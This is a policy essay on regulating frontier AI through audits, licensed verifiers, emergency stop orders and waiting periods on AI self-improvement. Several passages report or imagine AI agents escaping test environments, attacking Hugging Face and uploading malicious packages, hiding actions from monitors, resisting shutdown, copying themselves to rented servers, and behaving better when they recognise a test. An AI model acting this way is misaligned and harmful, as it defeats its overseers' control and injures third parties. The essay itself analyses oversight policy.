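Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets, which is mainly an argument for keeping their reports confidential. Competitors can tell what a developer is working on from how it divides its computing power, and in 2024 many companies stopped publishing even how much computation they used for training. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle commercially sensitive information. California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws.

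Hackers could steal confidential reports, and a government database describing how agents escaped from several companies would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. The FRONTIER Act limits access to officials who need the information, but it also lets every state attorney general opt in to receive the reports, and each office that opts in gives hackers another target. Congress could send the states a brief notice and keep the technical details on one secure federal system. Automation figures are easier to protect because they don't need to include code, model parameters or research methods.

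It is harder to ensure that an agency can use the reports it receives. California's Office of Emergency Services gets a "short and plain" description of an incident, but LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't let the office require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The office also can't share the quarterly summaries with other agencies, though New York's regulator can. LawAI wants California to be able to compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish its findings. Its proposal would also require companies to preserve the evidence for five years.

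Agencies also need a way to check the figures companies report. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that CAISI and industry develop verification technology together, including a data centre whose use of computing power outsiders could fully verify. Until such technology exists, an agency can compare a company's figures with its electricity use, chip purchases and accounts. This would expose a large lie about the total amount of computing, but it would give the agency little evidence of whether a particular chip was serving a customer or training the next model.

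## Independent testing and audits

An agency can compare a company's figures with its electricity use, but only people with access to the company can find out whether a safety test took place and was any good. The FRONTIER Act, the Illinois law, the White House accord and the companies' own proposals all call for outside checks of this kind. In debate, people often use "audit" for three different jobs.

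### Compliance, adequacy and testing

Suppose a developer promises in its safety plan to test every new model's ability to help design biological weapons, and to let only 20 named staff use any model that scores above 60%. A compliance audit checks whether the developer kept these promises, using the test records and the list of people with access. An adequacy assessment examines whether the plan would prevent harm if the developer followed it. The assessor might ask why the limit is 60%, or what would stop one of the 20 from copying the model. A model evaluation tests the model itself by measuring how well it performs tasks.

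Compliance audits are the easiest to require by law, because the company has already written down what to check. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares a published safety plan that nobody audits to Walmart reporting its income if there were no accountants to check it. But a company can pass a compliance audit by promising very little. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and uses a different one "for real".

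The Hugging Face incident shows why the difference matters. OpenAI was evaluating its models when they attacked, but a score for hacking skill would not have shown that they had left the test environment. A compliance auditor could have asked whether the team that saw the forbidden internet access in May reported it as company rules required, and an adequacy assessor could have asked whether such a rule existed.

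### Government testers

CAISI's official name is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to NIST. The change follows President Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence". Earlier bills and documents refer to the same body as CAISI.

Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons, which private testers usually can't. In May, CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so officials could see what the models could do. But CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, and NIST lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as CAISI's focus and doesn't mention automated AI research.

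The Associated Press (2026) reported on November 30 that CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. If an experienced evaluator costs $400,000 a year, CAISI's budget would pay for 25 evaluators and nothing else. The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Despite its larger budget, AISI, like CAISI, has no legal right to see a model.

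Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Congress should seriously consider letting the government do the assessments itself. Governments usually certify private assessors when officials can't handle the volume of work, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors also don't depend on those developers for fees. The work could grow as companies produce more versions of their models and use more models internally, so Khan thinks a mix of public and private assessors could be reasonable.

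However, government testers may not be independent of the president. CAISI's director resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration in a dispute with a developer, as this one has been with Anthropic, could press its testers for the result it wants. Congress could make that harder by giving the director a fixed term and having CAISI send its findings to Congress as well.

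### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act assigns adequacy assessments to private bodies called independent verification organizations. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Under that proposal, the government sets a goal and licensed private bodies compete to find the best way to reach it. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, argues that AI advances too fast for a legislature to write one testing method into law.

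An applicant for a licence must send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan. The plan must describe the applicant's tests and staff qualifications, and how the applicant will keep the tests up to date and follow up on weaknesses. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

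Suppose Halden, the hypothetical developer from the coverage discussion, has just passed $5 billion in revenue and hired a verifier. The verifier can demand unredacted records, question staff and examine internal systems. Its work also covers models that only employees use. Halden can impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, but the verifier must disclose any significant limit on its access.

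The verifier reports to Halden and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. Halden then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any weaknesses, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. By day 30, Halden must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this judgment and publish a redacted copy of the report.

The assessment continues between reports. If the verifier concludes that a new capability has invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it must say so within seven days. If it decides that one of Halden's models poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start only when the verifier reaches that decision, so a cautious verifier could spend weeks gathering evidence beforehand.

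The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, it has lost its independence or its methods have become obsolete. A verifier also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to make the changes it recommended. This gives verifiers a good reason to look hard for problems, but also a reason to protect themselves by recommending every precaution they can think of. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the Act lets people sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

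The Act's yearly compliance audit is much lighter than the verification duty and applies to smaller companies. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence, and the developer can restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The verifier has to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose Halden expects a model to produce $60 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of contributing to $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 4%, the expected damage is $80 billion and the model fails, so the verifier would have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% risk for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

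The Act sets no upper limit on risk, so a model with larger expected benefits could be allowed a larger chance of disaster. It doesn't specify whether the developer's profits count as benefits, or whether the people exposed to the danger must share in the benefits. Congress could cap risk regardless of benefits, though verifiers would find compliance with the cap just as hard to measure. The best argument for counting benefits is that some reduce catastrophic risk, for example when a model finds and repairs flaws in hospital software.

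ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* correctly objects that the developer, which has a strong incentive to release its model, does the first cost-benefit analysis and decides whether to go ahead. The Act requires a third party to assess risks under the developer's own framework, but no verifier has to examine or approve a model before release. The government can intervene after release, or earlier if it already knows of an imminent danger.

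The July text also fines a developer that doesn't respond to a verifier's report, but lists no penalty for failing to make the recommended changes. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is required. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would require a CAISI evaluation before release. But CAISI couldn't stop the release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. As Khan points out, the evaluation would be least effective when CAISI was busiest.

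### The aviation comparison

Unlike OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's, also from June, includes the power to block a release. Anthropic (2026) wants developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, hire external evaluators and disclose the results. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that qualified third parties would test for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could hasten those dangers. Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can use them.

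The comparison is helpful on when to require evidence of safety, because a manufacturer has to show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. It is less helpful on how to show safety, because engineers know what load a wing must bear and can bend one until it breaks, but there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improvement. An AI model can also do months of research inside a company before anyone outside uses it. In November, Amodei also called for risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

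Aviation certification has failed too. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking, and it certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI regulator with a small staff would face the same pressure to rely on the companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity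 nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

For its earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR worked mainly from documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on private evidence that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An embedded evaluator can also hear about problems that nobody has written down. If OpenAI had had an embedded evaluator in May, someone who understood the agents' message board might have heard about it.

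*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance for how far an audit's findings can be trusted. They range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Lawmakers could specify the required level in statute, so that a company couldn't comply by offering the auditor a short visit and documents it had selected. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all the work.

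Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have a regulator's authority, while METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. thezvi thinks neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, mainly because of concerns about intellectual property.

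Six people also can't read everything that a frontier company produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that the team would spend most of its time just keeping up, and that its findings should be treated as those of a pilot. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. A law could settle what the voluntary arrangement leaves to each company, including the size of the team and who can dismiss it.

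### Who pays, and who is qualified

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers choose and pay their own verifiers. The Act bans large developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. It leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary. None of this stops a developer from hiring someone else next time, and a verifier with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left.

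King expects competition among verifiers to improve standards, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive, but developers may not want a strict one either. Anthropic proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, which would make it harder for companies to choose a lenient one. Having the Under Secretary assign verifiers would address the problem more directly than further rules on fees.

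There are also too few qualified auditors. Khan writes that there is no meaningful pool of third parties able to audit frontier AI, and that expertise comes largely from working at the AI companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers may use specialist subcontractors, and the Government Accountability Office is to report yearly on whether there are enough verifiers. The reports would help Congress notice a shortage, but training people would still take time.

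The yearly audits under Illinois's SB 315 start in January 2028. The FRONTIER Act's assessments would be more frequent, but they could start much later. If the Act became law on March 1, 2027, officials would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If they issued the first licence six months after that, the largest developers would have until February 2029 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until August 2029. Congress could shorten the wait by giving CAISI the money and authority to do the first assessments itself.

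### How reliable are the tests?

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, about 13% of the time in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it thought it was being tested. Because a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns they associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more in some cases, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its good results. This method requires access to the model's internal workings, which is a reason for the law to give evaluators more than the ability to send the model questions.

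Passing a test also means little if the tester has overlooked the danger. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that evaluators should have to state and defend the assumptions they rely on. One is that they have thought of every way the model could cause harm. Experts can try to list what a criminal might do with a model, but an AI system acting on its own might find a method that no human had considered. Another assumption is that a safe substitute task is a good measure of the dangerous one. For example, a model that fails to plan how to produce a harmless microbe might still be able to help produce a dangerous one.

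Results can go out of date before the next audit. OpenAI's agents more than doubled their success rate on the longer research tasks between March and October 2026, while audits in Illinois would be a year apart. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report between assessments helps keep results current, provided that the verifier repeats its tests whenever a model changes substantially. Standards writers are also still catching up. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task.

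Testing can itself be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that cyber evaluators use models with reduced safeguards, and that their tests reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles. Running such tests thousands of times makes it more likely that a model will escape its test environment. More licensed testers would mean more places where this could happen, so a licence should require secure test environments as well as good tests.

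## Powers to stop or restrict a model

An evaluator who finds a model dangerous can do little if the developer disagrees and nobody has the authority to stop the model. In June 2026 the US government stopped two frontier models, but it had to use export law to do so.

On June 12, a Commerce Department letter ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. The order ended on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

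Officials used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence, which takes effect without the usual public rulemaking. Export law is poorly suited to taking a dangerous model offline. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, Americans could have kept using a model that the government considered too dangerous to leave online. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, neither the statute nor the regulations establish that access to a model is an export, which is also a problem for this approach.

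### An emergency order from start to finish

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a specific power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could stop all of these activities, or bar only certain users or purposes. It could also set conditions, such as letting the model run only without internet access.

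The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons.

Suppose the Act is in force in 2030 and Halden, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, is using a new model for its own research. Halden's verifier discovers that agents running on the model have broken into an electricity company's control systems without being told to.

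| Date in 2030 | What happens | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | The verifier refers the matter to the Secretary | Referral within 72 hours of judging the risk imminent |
| March 5 | The Secretary gives Halden three days to fix the problem | Notice and a chance to respond and fix it, unless the danger is too close; no set length |
| March 8 | Halden has done too little, so the Secretary serves a provisional order stopping all use of the model | The order takes effect at once and lasts at most 45 days, until April 22 |
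| March 11 | Four congressional committees have the order | Notice to Congress within 3 days |
| March 14 | Halden applies for a hearing | Application within 10 days of the order; decision within 30 days of the application |
| April 10 | The Secretary upholds the order after the hearing | The provisional order now expires in 7 days |
| April 15 | The Secretary issues a final order | A written finding; the order lasts 90 days, until July 14 |
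| April 20 | Halden sues in the federal district court in Washington | The court sets a schedule within 10 days; the order stays in force unless the court suspends it |
| June 1 | Halden asks the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary refuses on June 12 | An answer within 14 days |
| July 10 | The Secretary renews the order | A new finding on current facts, for up to 90 more days |
| August 3 | Halden meets the conditions stated in the order, and the Secretary lifts it | The Secretary has to lift it at that point and tell Congress within 7 days |

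Halden loses the use of its model for 148 days. If it secretly kept running the model, it could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Act defines "imminent" more broadly than its ordinary meaning. The definition covers "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm could be years away. A court might insist on the ordinary meaning, but Congress could avoid the dispute by stating how soon or how likely the harm must be.

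Halden also has to wait 38 days before it can challenge a provisional order in court, because the Act allows review only after a final order exists. The only exception is a claim that the Act or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. If the Secretary never issues a final order, a judge may never examine the evidence. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so officials could repeat it under section 8 without having to defend the facts in court, but a second provisional order against the same activity would need materially different facts.

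### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the Department of Homeland Security the power to stop or restrict a model, acting through the head of its cybersecurity agency and consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

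The department could act only after a "covered incident" outside structured testing. That means one of these things has already happened:

- the system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
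- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Three of the four don't require harm. An agent that deleted one line from a log to get past a monitor could be enough for the government to act, although its response would have to be proportionate. But if a laboratory test showed that a model could design a deadly virus, the department would have to wait for an incident, while section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary act on the test result.

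Section 8 assumes that a developer can stop its model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. Officials writing the rules would also have to consider requiring less drastic options, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

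After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's parameters and activity records, because deleting a misbehaving model may also delete the evidence of what went wrong. The company would also have to warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this, for example by inspecting the site.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the request would count as refused if the department did not reply within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, without having to wait for a final version as it would under section 8. But the order would have no expiry date, and ignoring it could cost the company $20 million a day. Congress could combine this bill's early access to a court with the expiry dates in section 8.

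### European withdrawals and American correction orders

The European Union already has such a power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and then request changes. At most, it can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

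The European Commission's *Article 93* is worded much more loosely than the American bills. It requires a withdrawal request to be "necessary and appropriate", but it doesn't require an imminent danger or set a deadline or expiry date. The Commission can also make a developer's own promises legally binding, which may fix a problem without a ban.

In practice the Commission has moved slowly. Its AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Nearly three months later, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently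 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December at the earliest.

One likely reason is staffing, since the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Another is that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these attacks (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Even a successful withdrawal would only take the model off the European market, and its developer could go on using it for research in California.

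Most safety problems call for a milder remedy than a shutdown. Suppose Halden's verifier finds that too many employees can copy a model's parameters, and Halden promises to fix this next year. Section 8 doesn't apply because no catastrophe is imminent, and the July text has no penalty for ignoring the verifier's recommendations. Lori Trahan's November 19 revisions would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

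Officials would probably use correction orders much more often than shutdowns, because a mistaken correction order would do less harm. With that option, they would also have less reason to call an ordinary weakness "imminent". The revised bill's full text still has to specify what counts as inadequate, how long a developer has to comply and who hears its appeal. If the standard is vague, an official could use repeated correction orders to redesign a company's products.

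### Where a stop order fails

These powers work best on a model that runs only on its developer's computers. Section 8 also covers altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so Halden couldn't escape an order by renaming the model or training a copy. But the order binds only Halden, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, so it wouldn't bind a criminal who had stolen the parameters. To stop a stolen copy, the government would have to find the computers it runs on.

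Open-weight models have the same problem on a larger scale, because thousands of strangers may already have copies. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, so it would not cover a developer that only publishes the parameters. A cloud company that sells access to the same model could be covered if it earned enough from doing so. When Lieu argued in August that Congress should pass the bill this year, he pointed to attacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), which are the models the bill could stop.

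An agent working on someone else's computer may still depend on a model on the developer's servers. Switching off the model then stops the agent, but anything the agent has installed keeps running. For example, turning off OpenAI's model would not have removed the malicious packages its agents uploaded to RubyGems. If an agent has copied its own model to rented servers, even the developer can't stop it. Section 8 wouldn't clearly bind a cloud company that had unknowingly rented out those servers, so Congress would need to give officials a separate power to have them disconnected.

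A shutdown can also do harm. In June, Anthropic took only hours to switch off a model available to hundreds of millions of people. If hospitals rely on a model to check prescriptions, or power companies use it to detect intruders, losing it overnight could injure people or help an attacker. Section 8 lets the Secretary exempt such users but doesn't require the Secretary to consider them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing rules under it. Neither bill makes hospitals practise working without the model, though such practice would probably help more than any wording in an order.

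Finally, officials may hear about a problem too late. In the Hugging Face case, even an order issued the moment OpenAI's staff identified the target would have come ten days after the attack began. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company another 15 days to report an incident. For fast-moving attacks, lawmakers would do better to require developers to pause agents when monitoring detects certain events, such as unauthorised internet access, and to let officials decide afterwards whether the agents can restart.

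### The danger of abuse and the danger of having no power

In June, the two sides gave very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and produce something with the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company added that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

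There is reason to have a written procedure whether Sacks or Anthropic was right. If Sacks was right, the government faced a serious danger with no suitable law, and if Anthropic was right, officials shut down a widely used product without a hearing, either by mistake or out of hostility. Anthropic had already called for a power to block releases, and it wants the process to be fair, transparent and based on technical facts.

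Favouritism is a risk whenever officials can choose which companies to restrict. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department also exempted a list of approved organisations before it lifted the order. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the terms of the exemption. An official who controls such a list can reward one company with access to the best model while denying access to its competitor.

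Section 8 would make favouritism easier to detect by requiring the Secretary to publish final orders and the reasons for them. But the Secretary would need a technical assessment only if the department had already published methods for making one, and section 8 doesn't require it to publish any. Congress could require the department to publish its tests, and require officials to explain any decision to restrict one model but not another with similar results.

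Political pressure is harder to prevent. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon when the letter arrived, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the restrictions. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce makes the final decision and can choose the hearing officer. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. Notifying Congress would bring some scrutiny, but review by a judge outside the department would be a stronger check. A court could review a provisional order within a week while the order stays in force, which would protect the company and still keep the public safe.

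The Cato Institute (2026) warns that AI companies now have to watch for other "creative" uses of existing law. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent these by making section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, an official could use export controls again by giving a different reason, such as a smaller cyber threat or access by foreigners. A broader ban would close this gap but could also block legitimate controls, such as those on selling a model to a hostile army.

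Honest officials can also be wrong, and a mistaken shutdown costs more the longer it lasts. Suppose a shutdown costs Halden and its customers $100 million a day and would prevent a possible $50 billion disaster. A seven-day shutdown costs $700 million, so it is worthwhile if the disaster is more than 1.4% likely. That threshold rises to 9% for a 45-day shutdown and almost 30% for the full 148 days in the Halden example.

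Officials can therefore justify a brief stop on weak evidence, but need much better evidence to continue it. Section 8 partly reflects this by requiring a full written finding for a final order and a new one for each renewal. Still, 45 days is a long time to keep an order in force on a preliminary determination. Congress could limit the first order to a week and let the Secretary extend it after showing a judge some evidence.

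## Slowing or banning self-improvement and superintelligence

An emergency order applies to a single model after somebody has found a danger in it. Lawmakers could instead restrict the process that produces such models. They could make developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one, or ban some kinds of AI.

### A waiting period between generations

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period as one of five principles for legislation. After finishing a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could make the wait much longer, and safety and security work would probably be exempt, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the terms in some detail. The wait would not by itself stop the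 developer from selling the model.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. Amodei says in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop at the point where one model's improvements start to speed up work on the next. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

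Suppose a company's best model can build a better one in 30 days. If each new model starts on its successor at once, the company completes about 12 rounds a year. A 90-day wait before each new model starts work would stretch each round to 120 days, so only three would fit in a year. The table also shows how much better the models would be after a year if each round improved them by 20%, and how many rounds would fit in a year if building a model took 90 days.

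| Wait | Length of a round | Rounds a year | Total improvement at 20% a round | Rounds a year if building takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 12 | 8.9 times | 4.1 |
| 14 days | 44 days | 8 | 4.3 times | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 90 days | 4 | 2.1 times | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 120 days | 3 | 1.7 times | 2.0 |

The last column is closer to the length of current frontier training runs, and at that speed a 14-day wait has little effect. The wait matters more as building gets faster. Even if a model could build its successor instantly, a 60-day wait would allow only about six rounds a year, so the law would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time.

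### What a waiting period leaves unlimited

The rule limits the number of rounds but not the gain from each one. A company with three rounds would have to slightly more than double its models' capability in each to match 12 rounds of 20% gains. It could get part of the way, because it would spend the time between rounds collecting ideas, data and chips for the next one.

Models that have already finished their wait can also keep doing research. Suppose Halden, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, finishes Model B on January 1 under a 90-day rule. B can't do research until April 1, but the older Model A can, and with its help Halden finishes Model C on January 31 and Model D on March 2. C becomes available for research on May 1 and D on May 31. Halden therefore gets a new research model every 30 days, even though each one waits 90 days. The rule still keeps B from helping to build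 C or D. How much that slows Halden depends on how much better B is than A at research.

Halden could also try to avoid the rule by releasing many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Congress could prevent this by requiring each upgrade to be measured against the last model that completed a waiting period.

The exemption for safety work is harder to write. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. A statute would presumably exempt that project, but a model with those skills could also look for cheaper ways to train its successor. A method that stops a model from cheating on its training tasks may make it safer and more capable.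 Officials could exempt only projects that an outside evaluator has approved in advance, and require the company to keep records of what the model did.

A rule against self-improvement would also have to deal with ordinary use of AI inside the company. Most of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic came from AI helping people. An engineer who asks a new model to fix one bug in the training code is using it to improve a future model. A strict rule would have to forbid that, but a rule that covered only models working by themselves would not affect most of today's acceleration.

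The wait also ends whether or not anyone has tested the model. Under Amodei's fifth principle, which addresses this, an agency such as CAISSI would set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements. It could block the training or use of a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent danger. Evaluators could then use the wait to determine whether the agency should block the model. If the agency had no power to block it, 60 days of testing might only produce a report that the company could ignore.

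### From "pacing" to a proposal

Amodei came to this position gradually. In 2023 an open letter asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He did not sign it, and still thinks the models of the time were too weak to justify a pause, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. The company also suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development. Scientific American said the proposal had few specifics, apart from a loose comparison with treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

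The term "pacing" comes from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", as quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Ball would let AI progress keep speeding up for now and limit a future acceleration. This is probably less strict than what many people expect when they hear "slowdown".

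Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on September 12. He cited the growing use of AI to build AI and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons for it. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). He thought delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research.

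The essay proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that competition law might stop companies from coordinating without government help, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*. He listed four increasingly ambitious levels of international agreement: a ban on clearly dangerous uses, shared tests before release, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and a broad slowdown or temporary halt, which he did not expect soon.

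Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all welcomed the essay. But it named no speed, so they had not agreed to any particular limit. The November proposal is specific enough to check against Amodei's own goal. Each round adds one wait, so 60-day waits would add up to a year after about six rounds, and Anthropic's 14-day waits after about 26. This assumes the company doesn't overlap its models the way Halden does.

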